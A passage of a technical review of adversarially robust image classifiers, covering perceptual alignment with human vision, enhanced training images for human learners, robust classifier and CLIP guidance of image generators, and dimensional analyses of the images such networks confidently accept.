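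This is consistent with the finding that standard networks had almost no effect on people. A side-by-side comparison can detect a bias far too weak to change the category a person names. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors when classifying a single perturbed picture, even at 16 levels. In a separate comparison, people preferred perturbations from a transformer to those from a convolutional network of nearly equal accuracy. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, as the gradients of robust networks also tend to do.

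Recordings from monkeys show a stronger effect at an earlier stage. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded small groups of sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognizing objects, and fitted a network model to their responses overnight. They used the model to design changes to new photographs that should raise the activity of chosen sites without affecting the others. The next day, the chosen sites responded strongly, although the changes were nearly invisible. The intended shift averaged about two and a half times the size of the unintended one, though the model generally overestimated the effect. The study shows that nearly invisible changes can affect late stages of vision, but it did not measure whether they change what an animal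 recognizes.

The choice between the readings matters more for some uses than for others. If the aim is to generate a picture that people see as a bird, it succeeds when they say "bird", however the search produced it. If the picture is supposed to be evidence, for instance of which animal stood in front of a camera, the right answer is still "dog". A person who says "bird" has made the same mistake as the classifier, partly because of the same search. Human review would then be a weaker safeguard than it seems, even if the reviewers never saw the classifier.

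The experiment also tested agreement only on pictures the search had chosen. Reznik and colleagues found many disagreements between people and robust classifiers on pictures selected to make the classifiers disagree with one another. Borji ran a search that makes large changes to a picture while keeping the classifier's original, correct answer. The objects in his CIFAR-10 examples dissolved into coloured noise while the classifier's confidence in the label stayed very high, and adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success. A robust classifier may therefore change its answer in roughly the places where people do, yet still give the original answer when nothing recognizable is left.

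Human judgement also varies between people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to steer a diffusion model towards ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one between a 3 and a 7, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For about 80% of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. One classifier's uncertainty about a picture was almost unrelated to people's (a rank correlation of 0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on human answers. They then adapted a separate model to each participant and used pairs of these models to make digits that two particular people would read differently, which worked better than a random baseline. A model of a specific person's judgement can therefore also be an optimization target, and an image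 is less likely to satisfy several judges with different habits by accident than to satisfy one.

### Enhanced pictures for human learners

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) raised a robust network's logit for the correct class within an L2 budget, making each picture a stronger example of what it already showed. Their goal was to help people learn, but the experiment also bears on whether a robust classifier's gradients merely exploit quirks of human vision. If they did, following them should teach people nothing about the real category.

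The first experiment used photographs of familiar animals. Participants saw each one for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Accuracy rose from 75% on unaltered photographs to 84% on those altered with a budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the photographs by larger L2 distances. The robust network's logit also predicted which unaltered photographs people would get wrong, better than earlier measures of difficulty did.

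They then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. The pictures' enhancement budget was 8 in the first of eight training blocks, halved with each block, and fell to zero for the last two. The programme also showed easier pictures first, judging ease by the robust network's logit. The final test used only unaltered, randomly chosen pictures. The margin of accuracy above chance was 58% higher than in the control group for moths, 72% higher for lesions and 33% higher for tissue, and training took 20–23% less time.

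For the first two tasks, Talbot and colleagues also tested each part of the programme separately. The table shows accuracy on the final test, where chance is 0.25.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Easier pictures first | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Easier pictures, in shuffled order | 0.58 | 0.45 |
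| Enhanced and easier pictures | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Better performance on unaltered test pictures after training on enhanced ones is stronger evidence than a forced choice about the optimized pictures themselves, because the enhancement can only help if it corresponds to something real. Among the moths, for example, it enlarged the wing spots that distinguish one of the species. Enhancement alone gave a significant benefit in both tasks when it tapered off, so at least some of what the robust network added was true of the categories. Choosing easier training pictures worked about as well. The full programme was not significantly more accurate than the better of its parts, although it was faster.

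These searches were easy because they started from a real example of the right class and moved it a distance of at most 8, compared with the 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used to turn one animal into another. Even so, Talbot and colleagues found that at larger budgets, harmless moles all began to look like smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out a real difference from melanoma, which tends to be asymmetric with irregular borders, but it hides how much harmless moles vary. The lesion photographs also came mostly from people with pale skin, so raising the melanoma score may push a picture towards the way melanoma looks on pale skin. Doctors who trained on such pictures could pick up the same bias, and would then be less likely to notice it in the classifier.

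## Steering image generators with robust classifiers and robust CLIP

The experiments so far optimized pixels directly, often with only a distance limit to keep the image from drifting into noise. An image generator adds another constraint because it is trained to produce images that resemble real ones. Pairing a generator with a classifier therefore shows what robust training adds when the generator already discourages noise.

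### Classifier guidance

In a diffusion model, a partly denoised picture is a mixture

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

of a finished picture $x_0$ and random noise ε, and $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. At each step the model estimates ε and removes a little of it. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol proposed also moving the picture at each step along the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the wanted class *y*. The picture then follows

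$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The first term comes from the denoising network and the second from the classifier. By Bayes' rule, when *s* is 1 and both networks are perfect, the sum points towards more probable pictures of class *y*. A larger *s* gives clearer but less varied pictures, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) explains that the method is practical because training a classifier takes much less computation than retraining the generator for every new condition.

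A classifier that guides a diffusion model has to classify noisy images, so it is trained on images at every noise level. According to *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025), classifiers trained only on clean images lose much of their accuracy on noisy ones and give unstable gradients. That paper calls noise-trained classifiers "robust", which is a weaker property than resistance to adversarial attack.

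After the classifier adjusts the picture, the next denoising step moves it back towards natural images, but may not fully correct it. Ho and Salimans suggested in 2021 that guidance resembles an attack on the Inception network used to compute FID, so it could improve FID without noticeably improving the images.

### A classifier that is robust at every noise level

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the guiding classifier with an adversarially trained one. They shrank each ImageNet training picture to 128 × 128 pixels, added a random level of noise, and then attacked the noisy picture with up to seven PGD steps within an L2 distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, alters each pixel value by less than one level out of 255. They stopped the attack as soon as the classifier gave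 a wrong answer, because a full attack on an already noisy picture could overwhelm the classifier early in training. They then trained the classifier on the attacked picture with its correct label.

They guided the same pre-trained diffusion model with this classifier and with Dhariwal and Nichol's original one, and generated 50,000 pictures with each. In the table, precision is the share of generated pictures that fall among the real ones. Recall, which measures variety, is the share of real pictures that fall among the generated ones.

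| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Standard classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Standard guidance lowered FID by 2.94, and robust training lowered it by a further 0.12, about 4% of the total gain. On CIFAR-10, FID barely changed, from 7.67 without guidance to 7.62 with the best standard guidance and 7.58 with the best robust guidance. The gap between standard and robust guidance is small partly because the "standard" classifier was trained on noisy images, which makes gradients more recognizable even without adversarial training.

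People saw a clearer difference when Kawar and colleagues showed them 200 pairs of pictures, one guided by the robust classifier and one by the standard classifier, with the same class and random seed. They asked which picture was more realistic and fitted the label better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's picture, 32.4% favoured the standard one's, and the rest expressed no preference. Among people with a preference, a majority chose the robust classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the standard one's in 31.5%.

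The two classifiers guided with different strengths, however, because each ran at the scale that had given it the better FID, *s* = 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the standard one. When both ran at 1, precision was 0.82 against 0.80 and recall 0.56 against 0.53, and at 0.5 their scores were almost identical. Stronger guidance could therefore explain some of the raters' preference, since a person comparing two single pictures can't see a loss of variety. Still, the robust classifier could run at twice the scale before FID got worse.

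The generator in this experiment also received the class label, so guidance counted the evidence for the class twice. Even if the networks were perfect, this would oversample the most typical members of a class, which helps explain why recall fell.

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes a standard classifier's logit gradients but not its probabilities. Kawar and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes this freedom because its attacks depend on the gradients. The argument doesn't hold up, because a PGD attack on the loss finds the same perturbations whichever function is added, so the adversarial loss doesn't change. The guidance doesn't change either, because it uses the gradient of a log-probability. A better argument is that ordinary training constrains a classifier's output only at the training pictures, while adversarial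 training also constrains it nearby.

### Refining finished pictures

A robust classifier can also refine images after they are generated. *BIGRoC* (Ganz and Elad, 2021) runs targeted PGD on each generated image to raise a robust classifier's probability for the image's class, while staying within a small L2 distance of the original. The method needs no access to the generator. If the generator isn't class-conditional, the classifier first predicts each image's class, with a correction that keeps the predictions evenly spread over the classes.

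The experiments used one publicly available robust ResNet-50 per dataset and adjusted only the search budget for each generator. The table shows some of the results. In the first, second and fifth rows, the classifier predicted the labels.

| Generator | Dataset | FID before | FID after | Inception Score before | Inception Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 152.04 | 88.68 | 3.05 | 6.27 |
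| WGAN-GP | CIFAR-10 | 22.62 | 16.28 | 7.49 | 8.15 |
| Class-conditional GAN | CIFAR-10 | 29.26 | 8.89 | 6.95 | 8.57 |
| Diff BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 4.37 | 3.95 | 9.48 | 9.61 |
| SNGAN | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 62.28 | 40.40 | 13.05 | 71.67 |
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 5.71 | 145.83 | 226.17 |
| Guided diffusion | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 2.97 | 2.53 | 141.37 | 169.73 |
| Guided diffusion | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 3.94 | 3.63 | 215.84 | 260.02 |

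Refinement improved the images from every generator, especially the weak ones. But it seldom made up for a poor generator. SNGAN's refined images still had a worse FID (40.40) than BigGAN-deep's unrefined ones (6.02). Inception Score improved far more than FID. For BigGAN-deep, it rose by 55% while FID fell by 5%, as one would expect if part of the change only made the Inception classifier more confident.

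The most useful comparison refined the same guided-diffusion images, which had an FID of 2.97, using the same kind of search but differently trained classifiers. A standard ResNet-50 worsened FID to 3.19, the noise-trained classifier that had guided the diffusion model improved it to 2.77, and the robust classifier improved it to 2.53. The robust classifier's result is also better than the 2.85 that Kawar and colleagues later got by guiding the same generator during denoising.

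The pattern was less clear for a weaker generator, WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10. Refinement lowered FID from 22.32 to 19.71 with a standard classifier, and to 18.79, 16.28 and 15.87 with robust classifiers trained at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The standard classifier thus achieved about 40% of the largest improvement. It may have added real class features to poor images or patterns that only the Inception network detects, and FID can't distinguish the two.

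In a survey of 100 pairs of pictures, more people preferred the one refined with the robust classifier in 83 pairs, and more preferred the original guided-diffusion picture in 12. But respondents only judged which picture looked better, and Ganz and Elad observed that their method mostly changes edges and textures and makes pictures sharper and higher in contrast, so an ordinary sharpening filter might have won some of those votes too.

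### Robust CLIP

Replacing the classifier with CLIP lets a user steer a generator towards any text. But standard CLIP readily gives noise high scores, so methods that search for images with high CLIP scores have relied on generators and other aids. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) instead tried to repair CLIP's gradients.

They fine-tuned only the image encoder of a pre-trained CLIP. For each batch of captioned images, five PGD steps changed the images within an L2 distance of 1.5 to make them match their captions less well. Training then adjusted the image encoder so that the changed images matched their captions again. Keeping the text encoder frozen saved computation and gave the image encoder a stable target. The L2 limit amounts to about one level out of 255 per pixel value, which is smaller than usual in work on robustness. They kept the limit small because they wanted better gradients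 more than robustness, and they feared that a stronger attack would make CLIP forget what it had learned from its original 400 million captioned images.

Ganz and Elad then swapped the new model into existing programs without changing anything else. One of these, CLIPDraw, makes a drawing out of smooth curves and adjusts them until CLIP's score for a text rises. It usually scores many randomly altered copies of the drawing at once, such as crops, because a pattern that wrongly raises the score for one exact arrangement of pixels often fails to do so for others. For 100 prompts, they checked how often two separate CLIP models could pick the right prompt for each drawing, which random guessing would do 1% of the time.

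| Model guiding the drawing | Altered copies | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| Robust CLIP | No | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Robust CLIP | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without altered copies, only the robust model produced drawings that the judges could match to their prompts. But the altered copies helped standard CLIP more than adversarial fine-tuning did, and with them, robustness added almost no further benefit by the second judge's ratings. Both judges were standard CLIP models, so they may have rated drawings made with standard CLIP too highly.

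The robust model also helped when it guided a search through the outputs of VQGAN, an image generator. Over 100 captions, the average similarity between pictures and their captions, as measured by a separate CLIP model, was 34.3 with the robust model and 33.4 with standard CLIP.

### Text to image without a generator

Ganz and Elad next removed the generator. They fitted one normal distribution per class to 16 × 16 pictures from 200 classes, drew samples from each, enlarged them, and used CLIP to select the sample that best matched the text. These starting pictures contain little more than coloured blobs. They then changed the selected picture's pixels over 1,000 steps to raise the robust model's score, averaged over randomly altered copies. Starting from random noise also gave meaningful pictures.

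On the same 100 captions, the average similarity was 36.8, higher than with VQGAN. A search with fewer constraints should reach a higher similarity, so this doesn't mean the pictures were better. On 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the method had an Inception Score of 18.7, slightly above the 17.9 of DALL-E, an early text-to-image generator with 12 billion parameters to CLIPAG's 150 million. Its FID was 42.3, worse than the 27.5 of DALL-E and the 12.2 of GLIDE, a diffusion model. The robust ImageNet classifier of 2019 also had a high Inception Score and a poor FID.

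The pictures often looked like cartoons or paintings, which Ganz and Elad give as a likely reason for the poor FID. Some didn't match their captions. In others, the search raised the score by writing parts of the caption into the picture. A prompt about a fiesta produced an attempt to spell "fiesta", and one about a town clock produced the words "town" and "tower". Robust training didn't prevent this form of reward hacking, since a written word is a large, legible feature that CLIP has learned to associate with the thing it names.

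The method still needed the altered copies, which *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) takes as a sign that the robust model's gradients on a single view don't contain enough information to produce a realistic picture.

### Later work

Few recent generators use a separate classifier. The usual method is now classifier-free guidance, introduced by Ho and Salimans, which compares the generator's own predictions with and without the class or text. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have used robust classifiers for narrower tasks or looked for ways to avoid them.

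*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* still relies on adversarial training, in this case to correct flow-matching models, which turn noise into a picture along a smooth path. Running the paths backwards from real pictures gives the points a path should pass through, and a classifier learns to distinguish these from the points the generator actually visits. Following the classifier's gradient then moves a half-finished picture onto a better path. On CIFAR-10, one such correction lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections no longer helped reliably. But a small denoising network trained for the same purpose reached 3.45 with a single correction, using half the compute per correction, and the experiments on larger pictures used only that network.

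Counterfactual explanations show the smallest change to a picture that would alter a classifier's decision, and researchers in this field have been moving away from separate robust models. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) explain a standard classifier without a robust one by pruning the standard classifier's gradient and relying on a diffusion model for realism. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) consider it fragile to depend on an external classifier that must process noisy pictures, and they build the classifier into the generator.

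Some work on CLIP constrains the search better instead of relying on robust models. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), a search that scored 32 altered copies of the picture at a time produced interpretable pictures even with standard CLIP, although robust models left much less fine-grained noise. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) builds a picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, and optimizes them together, giving the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) searches over the short code from which a decoder reconstructs a picture, and gets coherent edits from CLIP's gradients with no further tricks.

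### How much the generator contributes

When the generator was good, it accounted for most of the quality in these experiments. Robust training improved guided diffusion's FID by 0.12 during denoising, and refinement after denoising improved it by 0.44, while weak and strong generators often differed by 20 points or more. The robust classifier mattered most where the other constraints were weakest, as in CLIPDraw without altered copies. It also mattered when the search ran on finished pictures, because no later denoising step could correct the effects of a bad gradient.

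However, a generator only partly limits the search. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) steered FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, towards high scores on simple rewards. Rewarding blueness produced a flat blue picture without the artist and candles described in the prompt. Rewarding brightness in one region removed a welder who stood in the way. Adversarial training would not have prevented these failures, because the scores correctly measured blueness and brightness. ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference, caused a milder failure in which the lamps of a market became brighter but the rest of the scene stayed washed out.

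The limit weakens further if the generator itself trains on the reward, because its learned distribution of natural pictures can shift. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained this way reached high scores with unrealistic pictures full of artifacts, across a wide range of rewards. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack and cites robust classifier guidance as evidence that adversarial training helps. It argues that a fully robust reward model is impractical because it would need a very large model and a lot of labelled data. Instead, it takes gradients from a smoothed version of the existing reward model, made by perturbing both the model's weights and its input pictures.

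## Searching from noise until the classifier is confident

Most of the searches that produced recognizable pictures were helped by their starting picture, a generator or a distance limit. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli searched without such help, starting from random noise and continuing until the classifier was confident. Most of the results still looked like noise, even with some of the most robust classifiers available. This is the main evidence that the benefit of robust training has limits, although some of the conclusions Salvatore and colleagues draw from it are open to doubt.

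### The procedure

Salvatore and colleagues study what they call a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. The set need not be a smooth surface, so "accepted set" is a plainer name for it. To find one member of the set for class *c*, they draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1 and then repeat the step

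$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p_c(x^{t})\big)$$

Here $p_c$ is the network's probability for the class and α is the step size. Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but nothing else limits how far the picture moves from its starting point. The search stops when $p_c$ reaches 0.9. They then repeat the search from fresh noise, up to a million times, and measure how many dimensions the collected pictures span.

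Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the L-infinity list of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks' robust accuracy ranged from 0% to above 70%. The researchers left out networks that hide their gradients, because sampling from those would have taken far more computing power. With some of the more robust networks, the search worked only after they added momentum or noise to the steps. Two searches never succeeded, one for dogs on one network and one for horses on another.

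### Counting the dimensions of a set

The participation ratio measures how evenly the variation in a set of pictures is spread over different directions. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of the pictures along their principal directions, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose the pictures have only three pixels. The ratio is 3 if the three variances are equal and 1 if the pictures vary in only one direction. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio.

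Salvatore and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour estimate, which compares each picture's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours, since these distances become more similar as the dimension rises. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so for high-dimensional sets it gives only a lower bound.

### The results on CIFAR-10

Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class had a participation ratio of about 10, compared with about 3,060 for the accepted set of a standard network, out of a maximum of 3,072. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but still averaged about 250 for the most robust networks. On the nearest-neighbour estimate, the most robust networks averaged about 150, compared with 24 for photographs.

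Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues describe the gap between networks and people as exponential misalignment. Doubling the sides of a cube multiplies its volume by about a thousand in 10 dimensions and by about 10⁷⁵ in 250 dimensions.

They also show sample pictures from four of the networks. The table gives the participation ratios they report for particular classes, except for the first row, which gives the overall figure for a standard network.

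| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise in every class |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Nothing recognizable in any class |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Some recognizable dogs and horses |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Some recognizable horses, dogs and deer |

A network can therefore resist attacks on more than 40% of test pictures, yet a search that starts from noise can still produce only unrecognizable pictures, a much worse result than the earlier experiments would suggest. In both of the more robust networks, the recognizable samples came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, but the researchers judged the samples by eye and had only a few successes to compare.

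The nearest-neighbour estimates for single classes don't fit this pattern. They are 2,138 for the 71.07% network's recognizable dogs and at least 295 for the 43.21% network's unrecognizable dogs. The first figure is also hard to reconcile with the average of about 150 for the most robust networks. The participation ratio is the more consistent measure.

Other comparisons showed that the pictures robust networks accept only partly resemble photographs. In photographs, most of the variation is in coarse detail, and its strength falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. Pictures accepted by standard networks vary equally at every frequency, like white noise. Those accepted by robust networks lie in between, and vary more strongly overall than photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions of variation in accepted pictures with those in photographs.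 The overlap was about what chance would produce for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

### Standard CLIP and ImageNet

The same procedure can be run on CLIP with a text in place of a class. Salvatore and colleagues used ordinary descriptions, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and a string of random letters as a control. The participation ratio was around 20 for photographs of the described scenes and about 135,000, out of a possible 150,528, for standard CLIP's accepted sets. The set for the random letters was about as large as the sets for real descriptions, and the samples for every text looked like noise.

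The random letters don't describe anything a photograph could show, so a useful test would reject every picture for that text. Standard CLIP accepted pictures for it as readily as for a bedroom. A high CLIP score is therefore weak evidence of what an optimized picture shows, unless something else restricts the search, such as a generator or a requirement that altered copies also score well. The experiment didn't include an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP like Ganz and Elad's.

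Researchers already knew that standard classifiers can be confident about noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) reported that adversarially optimized noise completely fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while a network trained against such noise was less confident about it. Salvatore and colleagues added a way to compare many networks.

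The ImageNet experiments used nine classes and 13 networks, with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.8. Photographs of a class had a participation ratio of about 20. The accepted set of a standard ResNet-50, which classified 76.52% of ordinary photographs correctly, had a ratio above 130,000. The ratio again fell as robust accuracy rose. Samples from the most robust networks showed textures, parts of objects and patches of matching colour, but mostly not whole objects.

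The choice of ImageNet networks may have made this result worse. To separate robustness from accuracy, Salvatore and colleagues included only networks that classified at least 70% of clean photographs correctly. This rule would have excluded the much less accurate classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate images. The networks also came from L-infinity rankings. Gaziv and colleagues got a weaker effect from L-infinity training, so the results may not carry over to classifiers trained with an L2 limit.

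### From dimension to adversarial examples

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because accepted sets have so many dimensions. If a network's accepted set for "cat" extends in nearly every direction of pixel space, then any picture, including a photograph of a dog, is close to an image in that set.

They illustrate this with a toy model in which the accepted set is a solid ellipsoid with *d* dimensions inside a space of *D* dimensions. The centre of the ellipsoid and the starting picture are both random points, with each value uniform between 0 and 1. A uniform value has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two has a variance of 1/6. If the ellipsoid is wide enough, the starting picture needs to move only in the *D* − *d* directions that the ellipsoid lacks. The expected squared distance is then

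$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6}$$

For CIFAR-10, *D* is 3,072, and the formula gives these values:

| Dimensions of the accepted set | Expected squared distance | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,060 (standard network) | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 16.2 |
| 250 (most robust networks) | 470 | 21.7 |
| 10 (photographs of a class) | 510 | 22.6 |

The first row shows why a standard network is so easy to fool in this model. In the last two rows, however, reducing the dimension from 250 to 10 increases the distance by only about 4%, so robust networks would gain little from closing that gap. Within this model, the remaining vulnerability of the most robust networks must have some other source.

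Size matters as well as dimension. If the ellipsoid is too small to reach the starting picture's position in the *d* directions it does have, the search must also cover the shortfall, which the full formula includes as a second term:

$$\Big(\max\big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\big\}\Big)^2$$

Here *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, which is roughly the typical distance of its points from its centre. Uniform noise typically lies 16 from its own centre. A 3,060-dimensional ellipsoid with *R* = 16 would be about 6.7 from a random picture instead of 1.4.

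The measured distances followed the predicted trend. The squared distance from a random start to the accepted set was close to zero for standard networks and rose to about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional sets. In the toy model, the expected value is at most 512, whatever the size or dimension of the ellipsoid. At least two things could explain the higher measured value. Gradient ascent doesn't always find the nearest accepted picture, so the measured distance is an upper bound. Accepted pictures also often have extreme pixel values, which are farther from random noise than the toy model's average centre is.

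Distances from photographs were consistently a little shorter than distances from noise, but the two correlated strongly across networks. Salvatore and colleagues take this as support for using noise to study attacks on photographs. But a standard L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 can move a picture by at most about 1.7 in L2 distance, while the typical distance to a robust network's accepted set is more than 20. An attack also only has to make another class score higher than the correct one, which doesn't require a confidence of 0.9. The photographs on which robust networks still fail must therefore be unusually close to a boundary, and the average distance to a confidently accepted picture doesn't measure how many such photographs there are.

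An older line of theory reaches a similar conclusion about closeness from volume alone. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, extended it to attacks with a chosen target class. If a class region fills a share *V* of the space of all pictures, all but a share *q* of random pictures lie within a distance of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\pi}\ln\tfrac{1}{V}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\pi}\ln\tfrac{1}{q}}$$

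from it. For a region that fills a tenth of the space, 99% of random pictures lie within about 2.1, whatever the region's shape and however many pixels the pictures have. That is less than a tenth of the typical distance between two random CIFAR-10 arrays. A classifier with ten classes of similar volume would thus have every class close to nearly every noise picture.

The theorem has little bearing on photographs because it assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by shrinking the same images to several sizes, and found that real classes filled an exponentially smaller share of the space as the size grew. Larger images were still easier to attack. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the average squared change per pixel value needed for a 90% success rate fell about 6-fold on food photographs and more than 20-fold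 on another dataset, even for the most robust models.

Measured as total L2 length, however, the change to the food photographs grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Whether larger pictures are easier to attack therefore depends on how one measures the change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that geometry alone may not explain adversarial examples, and they leave open how much the data and the network's architecture contribute.

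### Noise left over from the start

The participation ratio depends on where the searches start, and for standard networks the starting point accounts for almost the entire result. Uniform noise has the same variance, 1/12 or about 0.083, in all 3,072 directions. If the search barely changes the noise before the network accepts it, the accepted pictures will have nearly the same statistics as the noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that the variances of pictures accepted by standard networks cluster tightly around 0.1. They measured a participation ratio of about 3,060 for the standard network, while a million pictures of pure noise would give about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because a finite sample lowers the estimate.

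The estimate should then change with the starting pictures. An informal online review of the paper repeated it from pictures of uniform colour and reported a participation ratio of about 3. These pictures differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so the estimate again matches the dimension of the starting pictures. Starting from photographs of other classes would presumably give a value close to that of photographs.

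The number 3,060 is therefore weak evidence about how much of pixel space a standard network accepts. The experiment does show that a tiny change is enough to make the network accept nearly any noise picture, but a set can be close to every point without filling much of the space, as a fine mesh of thin threads would. The comparison between dimension and distance is also partly circular, because the less a search changes its starting noise, the more of the noise's 3,072 dimensions remain in the result.

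The effect of leftover noise is harder to judge for robust networks. Suppose all the starting noise remained, and the accepted pictures beneath it varied as strongly as CIFAR-10 photographs do, with a participation ratio of 10. The combined ratio would be only about 54, because the few strong directions dominate the formula. If the pictures beneath the noise had half the contrast, the ratio would be about 360. So leftover noise could explain a value of 250 only if the search added fairly faint structure. The noise that Salvatore and colleagues added to some of the searches may also have raised the values for robust networks.

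Fort, Cubuk, Ganguli and colleagues, in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), had already measured the dimension of accepted sets in a way that avoids this problem. They started the search from a training photograph of a different class and let it move only within a random flat slice of pixel space through that photograph. Two flat slices generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. So if the search needs a slice of at least *d* dimensions to reach a probability of 50%, the accepted set has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − *d*.

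For a well-trained standard CIFAR-10 network, they found more than 3,000 dimensions in every class, regardless of the distribution of starting pictures. The high dimension of standard networks' accepted sets is therefore not just a result of starting from noise. The effective dimension still depends on distance, because it measures how wide the set looks from the starting picture, and a small set nearby can look as wide as a larger one far away.

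Fort and colleagues found the opposite relation between dimension and a different kind of robustness. Among networks without adversarial training, those with higher-dimensional accepted sets were more accurate on pictures with ordinary corruptions such as random noise and blur. More training data and wider networks also raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. A low dimension is therefore not in itself a sign of good perception, and the trend that Salvatore and colleagues found may be specific to adversarial training.

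### What people would accept

Salvatore and colleagues compare each network's accepted set with photographs of the class, but this comparison set is too small because people also recognize many pictures that nobody would photograph. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph could be shrunk to a quarter of the picture's area, with random noise filling the rest. If the shrunken photographs still have a participation ratio of 10 and ordinary contrast, the whole set of these pictures has a ratio of about 230. People who can make out a cat at that size would accept all these pictures as cats, so the human accepted set would have a participation ratio about as high as that of the most robust networks.

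The value of 10 for photographs is also in dispute, because Fort and colleagues gave a participation ratio of 260 ± 30 for single CIFAR-10 classes. They also reported that about 98 directions contain 90% of the variance within a class, and the two results can't both hold under the formula above. If 98 directions contain 90% of the variance, the sum of squared variances is at least 0.9²/98 of the square of the total variance, so the ratio can be at most 121. The later value of about 10 is within that limit, and the earlier value of 260 probably comes from a different calculation.

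The sample pictures are better evidence of misalignment than the dimensions. A robust network that classifies a noise-like picture as a frog with 90% confidence has made an error, whatever the participation ratio of the set that contains the picture.

### The confidence threshold

A threshold of 0.9 is harder for some networks to reach than for others. On ImageNet, standard networks often gave correctly classified photographs a probability of 85% or more, while robust networks gave them only 60–70%. Salvatore and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 for ImageNet, which was close to the standard networks' usual confidence but above that of the robust ones. They indicate that their CIFAR-10 threshold was also above the robust networks' usual confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that robust models were generally less confident than standard ones, even on clean pictures,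 in both their correct and their incorrect predictions.

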